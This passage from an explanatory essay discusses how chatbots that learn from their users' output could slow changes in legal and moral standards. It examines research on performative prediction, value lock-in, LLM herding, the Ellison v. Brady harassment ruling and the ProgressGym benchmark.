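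Retraining does not always reach a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the model's number is a half or more and 1 whenever it is less, so a retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. They prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the data can move per unit of change in the model, β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the training signal, and γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a model that learns an average by minimizing half the squared error, β and γ are both 1 and ε equals w, so retraining converges whenever w is below 1. With w at 0.9, it takes 22 rounds to reduce the initial distance by 90%.

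If independent judgment isn't changing and the model has no bias, the stable answer in the illustrative model is y. But at w = 1, every answer is stable. If landlords did whatever the chatbot suggested, its answer would match what landlords do, whether it said 12, 24 or 48 hours.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result, even by the developer's own measure of error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the model is a single number θ, the data z equal εθ, and the developer wants to minimize the loss −βθz + γθ²/2. If β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks toward zero, the only stable point. But once the data respond, the loss is −θ²/4, which is highest at zero. Each round therefore increases the loss, and the process converges on the worst model available. In this example, that happens whenever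 ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, which is within the range where Perdomo and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence.

This loss function is artificial, and the worst case doesn't arise when a model simply learns an average, as in the illustrative model. But the example shows that a model isn't necessarily good just because retraining no longer changes it.

Forecasters are usually tested for calibration, which requires that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that developers can always find forecasts that pass such tests, however people react to them, but that these forecasts can still be as bad as possible. Suppose a tenant's chance of winning in court always equals whatever a model forecasts. A model that gives every tenant a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless, because nobody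 can tell from it which tenants will win. A model that gives each tenant either 0% or 100% would be right every time, but its forecasts would determine who won.

Stability, optimality and calibration describe how well predictions fit outcomes. They don't measure whether 24 hours is fair to tenants or whether people would have chosen it for themselves. The theory also lacks data on how people react to models in practice. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and knew of no work that had recorded a distribution map by releasing different models in the real world. They also noted that people may take years to adjust to a new model, whereas the basic theory assumes they finish adjusting before developers retrain it.

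### The Lock-in Hypothesis

The illustrative model leaves out confidence, though people who feel sure of a view are less likely to change it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that a feedback loop can make a whole population confident of something false. In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system try to estimate a fixed quantity. Each person keeps collecting noisy measurements, tells the AI their current estimate and how sure they are of it, and receives the AI's combined estimate.

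The problem is that the loop counts the same opinion twice. Suppose a manager tells a chatbot that hourly checks are probably enough, and the chatbot learns this and later tells the manager the same thing. The manager takes the reply as an independent opinion and becomes more confident. The chatbot then learns from this greater confidence, although nobody has collected new evidence.

Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ1 the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ2 the weight each person gives to the AI's. If 100 people each report one unit of confidence and both weights are 0.1, the AI adds up ten units, and each person gets back one. Old evidence therefore returns at full strength. In general each round trip multiplies it by

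(N − 1)λ1λ2.

If this number is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a constant amount each round. Chance errors in the early measurements then outweigh later evidence, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group almost never reaches the truth. At 1 or below, new evidence eventually outweighs those errors. In their simulations, the group approached the true value at 0.9 and settled on a false one every time at 1.1.

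Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since with 100 people both weights need only exceed 0.1. But this assumes that the AI adds up people's confidence. If it averages it instead, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the product is just λ2, so lock-in requires people to count the AI's stated confidence at more than face value. They also note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. A chatbot with a hundred million users may still sound far more certain than any one of them has reason to be, but how certain it sounds depends on its design as well as on how many users it has.

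A system that knew where each report came from could avoid much of the double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to give less weight to reports that only repeat an earlier one. In a simulated loop of three rounds, each adding an AI report and one to three people repeating it, this training reduced measures of drift and error by 65% to 91% on average, depending on the measure and the underlying model. The simulation supplied the origin of each report, but a developer who finds a staff manual online usually doesn't know its origin.

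Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy, which the rest treated as an expert, read all their opinions and sent back a summary, and the 100 copies then revised their opinions. On every topic the opinions converged, usually near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On whether people will remember Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier, the opinions started in two camps with an average near the middle and clustered at about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

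The convergence was to be expected, since the researchers told copies of one model to consult the same trusted source and gave them no new evidence. The extreme endpoint is more informative because it shows that the loop shifted the group's opinion as well as homogenizing it. Simple averaging would have left the group near the middle.

### What WildChat shows

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a free website over about a year. They used a model to extract the concepts from these conversations, sorted them into a tree of related topics, and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is 1 when the concepts in a set of messages are all unrelated and 0 when they are all the same.

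They first tested whether diversity fell over time. Among these value-related concepts, diversity fell for users of GPT-4 and rose for users of GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. When they counted all concepts, diversity fell for both groups.

They then asked whether the trend bent downward when the website switched to a new version of a model, reasoning that each new version had learned from more recent human data. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of the switch would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches in the data, though other measures gave less consistent results for one of the GPT-3.5 updates. When Qiu and colleagues followed the 1% most active users and controlled for user identity, the estimated effect of updates was negative on all six measures but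 statistically significant on only two. The effect on the main measure was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

This is suggestive evidence that updates affected what people wrote about, but it is weaker evidence of a feedback loop. A new version differs from the old one in its abilities and style as well as its training data, so people may have started using it for a narrower range of tasks. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare it with a version that had the same abilities but had learned nothing from recent users. The data also cover only three switches and have a gap of about four months for GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why diversity dropped.

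The measure also captures which subjects people raise, not what they conclude. If users stop asking about religion, the messages become less diverse even if the users' beliefs stay the same. A thousand landlords who all ask about notice periods could also come to hold identical views without affecting the measure. WildChat therefore provides little evidence about whether judgments of reasonableness have converged.

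### Cascades among AI agents

AI systems increasingly respond to one another's choices as well as to people's. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied the effects in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted Music Lab, a well-known 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Their version used 48 newly generated songs and 168,480 AI agents running on thirteen models. Each agent saw the titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

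For each model, an independent group of agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations, which shows what the agents preferred on their own. Sixteen other groups saw a running count of recommendations from their own group only, and half of these also saw the most popular songs at the top of the list.

Every model's recommendations shifted away from its independent ones when it saw the counts. By a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the average shift was about nine times as large as that of people in Music Lab when the list was in random order, and four times as large when it was ranked by popularity. Separate groups running on the same model also made different songs popular. For all thirteen models, the choices of the first thirty agents in ranked groups predicted later popularity better than the independent preferences did.

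In 15 of 16 Music Lab groups, the second half of people's downloads matched their independent preferences better than the first half did. The AI groups did not consistently improve in this way, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. If agents judged lease terms in the same way, two cities whose residents independently favored the same notice period could end up with different ones, depending on which answer became popular early. The illustrative model can't produce this result, because with w below 1 it reaches the same endpoint from any starting point.

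These figures may not carry over directly. The agents read lyrics while the people heard music, so the task may explain some of the difference between them. Each group of agents also consisted of copies of one model, and the agents had no particular reason to be accurate. More capable models followed the crowd less (the correlation between capability and departure from independent choices was −0.85 with ranked lists), and GPT-5 came close to the human level. Developers have released considerably stronger models since. But less herding didn't guarantee that a group would correct itself.

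### Where real standards differ from the model

The illustrative model's most doubtful assumption is that people keep forming independent judgments while using the chatbot. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, even people's first answers drifted toward the network's. If each round starts from judgments that the previous round changed, the spread is multiplied by 1 − w each time. With w at 0.3, only 17% of the original spread would remain after five rounds. New experiences and new generations would restore some variety, but even a modest weight could homogenize people's judgments over time.

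The model also assumes that everyone hears the same answer. If a chatbot flatters each user instead, the spread need not shrink at all.

As a model gets further from people's own views, w is also unlikely to stay constant. Tomašev and colleagues assume that use falls steeply as the disagreement grows. With their usual settings, the chance that a person uses the assistant is 95% when the gap between their values is 0.1, and 29% when it is 0.5. This drop protects people against a chatbot that suddenly recommends two weeks' notice, but much less against a gradual lag, because people change along with the model and the gap they notice stays small.

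Some standards also face independent checks. If a grocer checks the floor too seldom, customers fall, and checking too often means spending more on wages than necessary. These pressures don't depend on what anyone has read, so they pull practice toward something other than the last model's answer. Notice periods have no such obvious test. A legislature can also change a standard all at once, which equations based on gradual averaging don't allow for.

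### An experiment to measure w

The pension study *Do People Follow AI Advice?* varied the content of the advice, not just whether people received any, which suggests a way to measure the weight people give a model. Suppose researchers randomly assigned landlords to hear from a chatbot that either 18 or 30 hours' notice is reasonable. Neither figure would seem outlandish, since both are well within the range of answers people give unprompted. If the 30-hour group's average notice were later 3.6 hours longer than the other group's, k would be 3.6 divided by 12, or 0.3. With 250 landlords in each group and a standard deviation of 12 hours, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.09.

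Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for people who have agreed to take part, which wouldn't require the chatbot company's cooperation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, describe an experiment that used such an extension to measure how a search result's position affects clicks. They show that an effect measured on individuals can give a lower bound on a company's power over a whole population, but only if the individuals don't influence one another.

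Landlords do influence one another, so researchers would have to assign whole towns to groups to measure w. In some towns participants would hear 18 hours, in others 30, and in a third group the extension would withhold any number. Researchers would record the notice landlords gave, including landlords who had never asked a chatbot. Dividing the difference in notice between the 18-hour and 30-hour towns by 12 would estimate w for that level of participation. Comparing w with k would show how much of the influence passed from one person to another. The study would need many towns, because landlords who copy their neighbors don't count as separate observations, and it would have to run for a year or more, because leases change slowly.

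Even this would measure only half the loop. To test the other half, researchers could retrain a small model every few months on leases and advice from the towns that used it, and a second copy on material from the towns that received no number. If the two copies drifted apart, and the first came to resemble its own earlier answers more than the second did, the difference would show how much of the standard the model had learned from its own output.

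## Value lock-in and the ways moral norms change

If chatbots delay landlords from giving longer notice before entering by five years, tenants lose some privacy in the meantime. People who write about value lock-in worry that the same process could slow or stop much larger changes, on the scale of the abolition of slavery.

Early versions of this worry were more about language than law. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) points out that social movements change norms partly by changing how people describe things. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people, wrote about them sooner, and expanded articles on older ones. A model trained before such a change keeps the older descriptions, a risk the paper calls "value-lock".

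*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes a feedback loop. People used to refer to doctors as "he" by default. If a model still does, its users may too, and developers will train later models on what those users write.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill gives Confucianism as an example of value lock-in. China's Han dynasty favored it over rival schools, and it stayed influential for about two thousand years. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could preserve values more reliably than any dynasty, because software doesn't age and its owners can copy it exactly.

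To get from a slower legal standard to permanently stalled moral progress, the argument needs five claims:

1. Language models learn the norms of the past and mostly repeat the common ones.
2. People and courts rely on models enough to slow changes in standards.
3. Moral progress happens through changes of this kind, so it slows down too.
4. The slowdown holds back good changes more than bad ones.
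5. The slowdown doesn't end, because each generation of models and people passes the same values to the next.

### Old text and slower standards

There is good evidence that models learn past norms. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on text written after their training data. Making the models larger didn't help, but training them on newer text did. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up with social movements. That was plausible in 2021, but developers now release new models every few months. More frequent retraining doesn't solve another problem they raised. A movement that journalists ignore leaves little text behind, and news coverage favors dramatic or violent protests over peaceful ones.

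Models may slow changes in standards, but this is less certain. At the weights measured in experiments, a norm would lag by roughly one generation of models, or more if people also copy one another. The delay should be longest for minor matters that people seldom write about, such as floor checks.

This is a difficulty for the lock-in argument, since few people would call a floor-check schedule a question of moral progress. The best reply is that many moral causes look minor at first. In 1970 hardly anyone wrote about a boss's advances to his secretary as a form of discrimination, so a model trained then would have had few examples of that view to learn from.

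### How dissenters, new words, lawsuits and juries change norms

Moral change often starts with a few people who disagree with nearly everyone around them. In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici and his colleagues asked groups of six to name the color of blue slides. Two members of each group worked for the researchers and called every slide green. The other four answered "green" about 8% of the time, compared with about 1% when the two called only some of the slides green. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) studied how large a determined minority has to be to change a group's convention. Online groups first agreed on a name for a pictured face, and then a few members pushed a different name. The groups tended to adopt the new name once those members made up about a quarter of the group.

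Chatbots could make it harder for a minority to change a norm if they behave like group members who never change their minds. Five dissenters are a quarter of a group of twenty, but only a sixth if the group also includes ten chatbots that keep repeating the old name. This extrapolates from a game about names, and people hold moral convictions more firmly than they hold a choice of name.

Dissenters also need words for what they object to. Carmita Wood quit her job at Cornell University to escape a professor's repeated advances, and the state refused her unemployment benefits. In 1975 the women helping her realized they had no name for what had happened to her and to many of them, and they settled on "sexual harassment".

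Someone then has to sue, and judges may at first reject the claim. *A Reasonable Woman Approach to Hostile Environment Sexual Harassment* (1992) describes how this happened with early sexual harassment cases in the United States. In 1974 one trial judge blamed a woman's treatment on an "inharmonious personal relationship" with her supervisor. In 1975 another feared a federal lawsuit every time one employee made an advance to another, and remarked that employers would be safe only if their employees were asexual. A third judge accepted a harassment claim in 1976, and appeals courts threw out the 1974 and 1975 rulings in 1977. Federal guidelines followed in 1980, and the Supreme Court recognized harassment claims based on a hostile working environment in 1986.

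A model trained on the court opinions of 1975 would probably have predicted that a woman considering a lawsuit was likely to lose, and that prediction would have been sound. The law changed because some women sued despite poor odds.

Juries can change a norm without announcing it. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth forty shillings from a house was a hanging offense. Juries that thought this too harsh often spared defendants by valuing the goods at thirty-nine shillings, whatever they were worth. Parliament eventually reduced the penalty.

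These examples support the claim that moral change happens in the kinds of settings where people now consult models. They are also all successes, which historians remember better than failures. Many dissenters never won over even a quarter of any group, and some of them deserved to fail.

### *Ellison v. Brady*

Kerry Ellison worked for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A co-worker, Sterling Gray, asked her to lunch several times and then wrote to her. In one note he said he had cried over her the night before. In a longer letter he described watching her from far away and promised to write again. Her supervisor read the first note and called it sexual harassment. The IRS transferred Gray, but he asked to come back after three weeks, and the agency decided six months apart would be enough.

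Ellison complained and lost three times. The Treasury Department found no pattern of harassment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination, thought the IRS had done enough. A federal trial judge considered Gray's conduct "isolated and genuinely trivial" and ruled against her without a trial.

The Supreme Court had said that harassment must be "severe or pervasive" enough to create an abusive workplace, but it had not said whose point of view courts should use to judge this. In *Rabidue v. Osceola Refining Co.* (1986), a case about pornographic posters and obscene insults, another appeals court had asked how a reasonable person would react. It found the effect on the plaintiff trivial, partly because such images were common elsewhere in society. By 1991, five federal appeals courts were using the reasonable-person test.

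The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled for Ellison in *Ellison v. Brady* (1991) and sent her case back. It held that judges should ask what a reasonable woman would think. The majority reasoned that women are far more often victims of rape and sexual assault, so they have more cause to wonder what a stranger's attention might lead to. A test that ignored this would tend to reflect men's experience.

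Suppose the trial judge could have asked a model trained on everything written up to 1990 whether a reasonable person would find Gray's conduct abusive. Nobody can know how it would have answered, but *A Reasonable Woman Approach to Hostile Environment Sexual Harassment* cites a 1980s survey that suggests what might have happened. The survey asked men and women how they would feel if someone at work asked them to have sex.

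| Whose answers | Flattered | Insulted |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 67.2% | 15.0% |
| Women | 16.8% | 62.8% |
| Half men, half women | 42.0% | 38.9% |
| 67% men, 33% women | 50.6% | 30.8% |

The last two rows are weighted averages. In an evenly mixed population, "flattered" is slightly more common than "insulted", although most women would feel insulted. The final row uses the share of men among Reddit's American users in 2016. Bender and colleagues cite that figure because OpenAI chose the training text for an early model by following links from Reddit. With that mix, about half the answers are "flattered". Gray hadn't asked Ellison for sex, so the survey fits her case only loosely. But a model that reported the most common reaction could easily have told Ellison that she was overreacting, which would have helped her employer.

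The same text also contained material that supported Ellison, including the survey itself, a dissent in *Rabidue* that proposed a reasonable-woman test, and a 1990 ruling in which a different appeals court adopted a similar test. If Ellison's lawyer had asked how women would see the letters, the model might have given an excellent answer. But the Ninth Circuit's contribution was to change the question, and a model that only answers the question it is given offers a judge no reason to change it.

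The ruling was controversial. Judge Stephens, who dissented, objected that the law was supposed to make workplaces neutral between the sexes, that men suffer harassment too, and that the majority had no evidence that men can't see such conduct as women do. The majority had said that a man's claim would be judged by the standard of a reasonable man. Haag (1993) gave *The Reasonable Woman Standard* the critical subtitle "Perpetuating Sex Discrimination in the Workplace". Blackwood, in *The Reasonable Woman in Sexual Harassment Law and the Case for Subjectivity*, described a Vermont judge who had given a jury the reasonable-woman test as one of a handful of progressive judges.

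In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), the Supreme Court used the words "reasonable person" in its standard for workplace harassment, but the Ninth Circuit continued to ask about a reasonable woman, including in a 2020 opinion reproduced on FindLaw. American courts have therefore tried two versions of the standard for more than thirty years. If every judge had consulted the same AI model in 1990, the courts might have tried only one.

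### What counts as moral progress

People who agreed that harassment was wrong still disagreed about whether *Ellison* was progress, so anyone who claims that models hold back progress needs to explain what counts as progress.

Philosophers have offered several accounts of moral progress. Ruth Macklin proposed in 1977 that a society progresses morally when it becomes more sensitive to suffering and shows more respect for human dignity. Peter Singer describes an expanding circle of beings whose interests people take into account. Philip Kitcher thinks of progress as solving the problems people have, without assuming that morality has a final goal. All three accounts can count the abolition of slavery as progress, but they are less useful for judging *Ellison*, because the majority could say that it took women's fear seriously, while Stephens could say that treating men and women alike is a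 form of respect.

Skeptics raise the simpler objection that people judge the past by their present values, so almost any series of changes will look like progress to those who live at the end of it. The direction of change is therefore poor evidence of progress by itself. This doesn't prove that the abolition of slavery was merely a change of taste, since there are reasons against slavery that don't depend on when one lives.

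New ideas have also made things worse. Many educated Americans in the early twentieth century considered eugenics modern and humane. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, more than thirty states eventually passed one, and doctors sterilized over 60,000 people. A widely trusted model trained on nineteenth-century text might have slowed the spread of eugenics.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that slower change holds back good changes more than bad ones. Its defenders can argue that models favor majorities and that moral improvements usually begin with minorities, but eugenics also began with a minority. They have a better case when the people who suffer under a norm write less than those who benefit from it, as was probably true of harassment in 1970. The judgments of a model trained on that text would be especially slow to reflect the sufferers' complaints,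 and the delay would favor those who benefit from the norm.

### Stability, agreement and better arguments

Some norms should be hard to change. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and fewer than 1,400 in 1904, after the state adopted rules designed to exclude them. A public that firmly believed in equal voting rights might have resisted these rules more. MacAskill accepts a version of this point, which he calls the lock-in paradox. People may have to lock in some things, such as free speech, to keep a society open to moral change.

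Growing agreement isn't always a loss. John Stuart Mill thought human well-being could almost be measured by the number of important truths that people no longer dispute. But he worried that people would forget the reasons for these truths, and he wanted teachers to keep presenting the case against them. If nearly everyone who consults a model concludes that slavery is wrong, the lack of variety isn't a loss. Agreement becomes a problem when people can no longer explain why they hold a view or wouldn't notice a good objection to it.

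Models can also bring up arguments that a majority has overlooked, and their counterarguments sometimes change people's minds. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a model draft statements that groups of British participants could agree on, then revise them in response to criticism. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and the successful statements included dissenting views without overriding the majority's position. The groups also became less divided, so the model made opinions more alike, but after members had given their own views and answered other people's objections.

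Whether a model helps or hinders dissenters seems to depend largely on its design and on what people ask it. For example, a chatbot would have helped Ellison if it had reported what most people thought of Gray's letters and added that most women and at least one appeals court judge disagreed.

### From a delay to lock-in

A delay can do serious harm without being permanent. If reliance on a model had delayed *Ellison* by five years, women in nine western states would have faced the older test until 1996, and some would have lost cases they should have won. But the ruling would still have come, whereas lock-in would require several other things to go wrong at the same time.

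For a norm to lock in, people's own experience would have to stop producing new judgments, or those judgments would have to stop mattering. Ellison found Gray's letters frightening, and a chatbot probably could not have talked every woman in her position out of that reaction. While such reactions persist and people can act on them, the weight on the model stays below 1 and the norm keeps changing. Developers would also have to keep passing on the same values, although they rewrite their models' principles from time to time. Rival models, dissenting courts and foreign countries with different norms would have to disappear or lose their influence, and legislatures would have to leave the standard unchanged.

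In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe two ways values might become locked in. In one, technology perpetuates the values of a particular powerful group. A government that controlled the only available models, the courts and the police could deliberately remove most of the obstacles to lock-in. This seems the more serious danger, but it depends much more on political power than on the feedback loop, because a dictator could impose values even if chatbots didn't learn from their own output.

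A society can get stuck in a bad equilibrium that is hard to leave. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found something like this in Riyadh. Most of the young married men they surveyed privately supported letting women work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men did. Among the men who were then told the true figure, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of those who weren't told.

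A chatbot could correct or reinforce people's mistaken beliefs about what others think. If it accurately reported current private opinion, it would do what Bursztyn and colleagues did, but for millions of people at once. If it relied on what people said in public, or on ten-year-old text, it would confirm the mistake and might keep a norm in place after most people had stopped believing in it. Even so, a single accurate survey partly corrected the mistake in Riyadh. For such a mistake to last for centuries, something would have to prevent accurate surveys or make people distrust them.

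The feedback loop in reasonableness judgments can contribute to lock-in, but it can cause it alone only if people and the AI reinforce one another's confidence as strongly as *The Lock-in Hypothesis* requires.

### Whether a model can be wrong about what is reasonable

This section has so far assumed that a standard can be mistaken, which is controversial. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. One can similarly ask whether a community accepts conduct because it is reasonable, or whether the conduct is reasonable because the community accepts it.

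Suppose conduct is reasonable simply because the community thinks so. Tenants and landlords think 36 hours' notice is reasonable, but a chatbot says 24 hours is, and within a few years everyone believes that. The chatbot's answer was wrong at first and became right because people believed it. On this view, the community can't have ended up with the wrong number, but people can still object to how it got there. Tenants might say that a company they never elected changed their rights by mistake.

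On this view, if most people in 1975 saw nothing wrong with a supervisor's advances, the women who called them unreasonable were mistaken, and became right only when they had persuaded enough people. Courts don't generally talk that way. The *Ellison* majority wrote that Congress had not passed the law against job discrimination "to codify prevailing sexist prejudices", so in its view popular opinion could fall short of the statute's purpose.

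If what is reasonable doesn't depend on what the community believes, and is perhaps fixed by fairness or by the costs and benefits of care, then the whole community can be wrong and the feedback loop can hide the error. Agreement among many people is normally good evidence, but only if they judge independently. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question and judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one model that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, but their unanimity makes them look more reliable than the independent group.

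A middle position is that reasonable conduct is what people would approve of if they were well informed, heard from everyone affected and made up their own minds. This ties the standard to the community but allows the community to be wrong at a given time. It also explains why the loop is bad even when the final answer is fine, since people who repeat a model's judgment haven't made up their own minds. Nobody can observe what people would think under ideal conditions. Researchers can at best get closer, by asking people before they consult a model and making sure the people they ask have heard from those the norm hurts.

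The mixed account of reasonableness combines the typical and the ideal, so it has the problems of both. A model can make its description of typical conduct come true, and it can mislead people about the ideal without anyone noticing.

### ProgressGym

One response to lock-in is to train models on how values change instead of on the values of one moment. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "progress alignment" and provides data, models and tests for it.

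The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, laws and newspapers. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. These eighteen models stand in for people of the past. To compare the models' values, the researchers asked each one thousands of moral questions and summarized its answers as 19 scores on matters such as loyalty and deception. Two models count as similar if their scores, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction.

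An AI then goes through the centuries one at a time, learning from the choices of each century's stand-in. In the first of three tasks, it has to match the values of the current century. In the second, its values should also resemble those of later centuries. The third simulates a feedback loop in which the stand-in for people learns partly from the AI and partly from the next century's historical model. The score depends on how closely the stand-in's values come to resemble those of later centuries.

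Qiu and colleagues compared training an AI to follow current values with extending past trends and training it on the predicted values. The table gives each strategy's best score.

| Task | Perfect score | Following | Predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match current values | 8 | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Anticipate later values | 45 | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Influence people and learn from them | 45 | 38.65 | 38.96 |

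Predicting the future did not produce the best score even on the task designed to reward it. It helped considerably with one of the two training methods (29.49 against 23.25 on the second task), but following did better with the other. On the feedback task, the difference was tiny. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

The feedback task is also a weak test of lock-in. Each round, regardless of what the AI does, the simulated people learn from the next century's historical model, so much of the progress is built in. The benchmark results include no run without an AI, so they don't show whether the AI slowed that progress. In the published pseudocode, the AI learns from the original historical models rather than from the people it has influenced. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they included the AI's influence on people but not the people's influence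 on the AI.

The models may also be poor stand-ins for people of the past, as the researchers acknowledge. They found that the models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and the training text is overwhelmingly English. Llama 3 was trained on modern writing before any medieval text. When asked about God and the King, the thirteenth-century model writes that "in many monarchies" people consider the king appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject.

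A deeper objection is that a past moral trend doesn't show which direction is right. Two of the three tasks Qiu and colleagues use reward resemblance to later centuries, which treats later values as better, although they describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress. If the tests had worked in decades instead of centuries, a critic of eugenics in 1920 would have scored badly for disagreeing with the views of the next twenty years.

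The method of prediction makes this concrete. It records people's choice between two answers as +1 or −1 and extends the sequence. If a choice was −1 in the last century and +1 in this one, a straight line gives +3 for the next, and the AI trains on that preference three times over. A more elaborate version fits a curve through three centuries and looks two centuries ahead. By the formula in the paper, its prediction is

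6 × (this century) − 8 × (last century) + 3 × (the century before).

Suppose people accepted slavery in the first of three centuries (−1) and rejected it in the next two (+1 and +1). The formula gives 6 − 8 − 3 = −5, which predicts a strong return to accepting slavery. No one would endorse that prediction, but the reasons for rejecting it come from moral argument, not the sequence of numbers.

Tianyi Qiu, who led the project, later led "The Lock-in Hypothesis", which looked for the loop in conversations with real users. It may help show whether there is a problem, but it doesn't settle what a model should aim for if there is one. A model that followed current opinion closely would at least reflect changes in opinion sooner. A model that moved ahead of opinion would require its developers to decide which changes are improvements, and a wrong guess would shift everyone's norms at once.

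Qiu and colleagues recognize another limit of their method. It predicts how people will answer a fixed list of questions, but moral progress often depends on new concepts. Before 1975 nobody could have put "Is this sexual harassment?" on the list, and before the late 1980s few judges would have thought to ask about a reasonable woman. The researchers suggest that AI might help by doing moral philosophy as well as extrapolating from data. A model could perhaps have proposed either idea, but women like Wood and Ellison would still have had to recognize their own experience in it and bring a claim.
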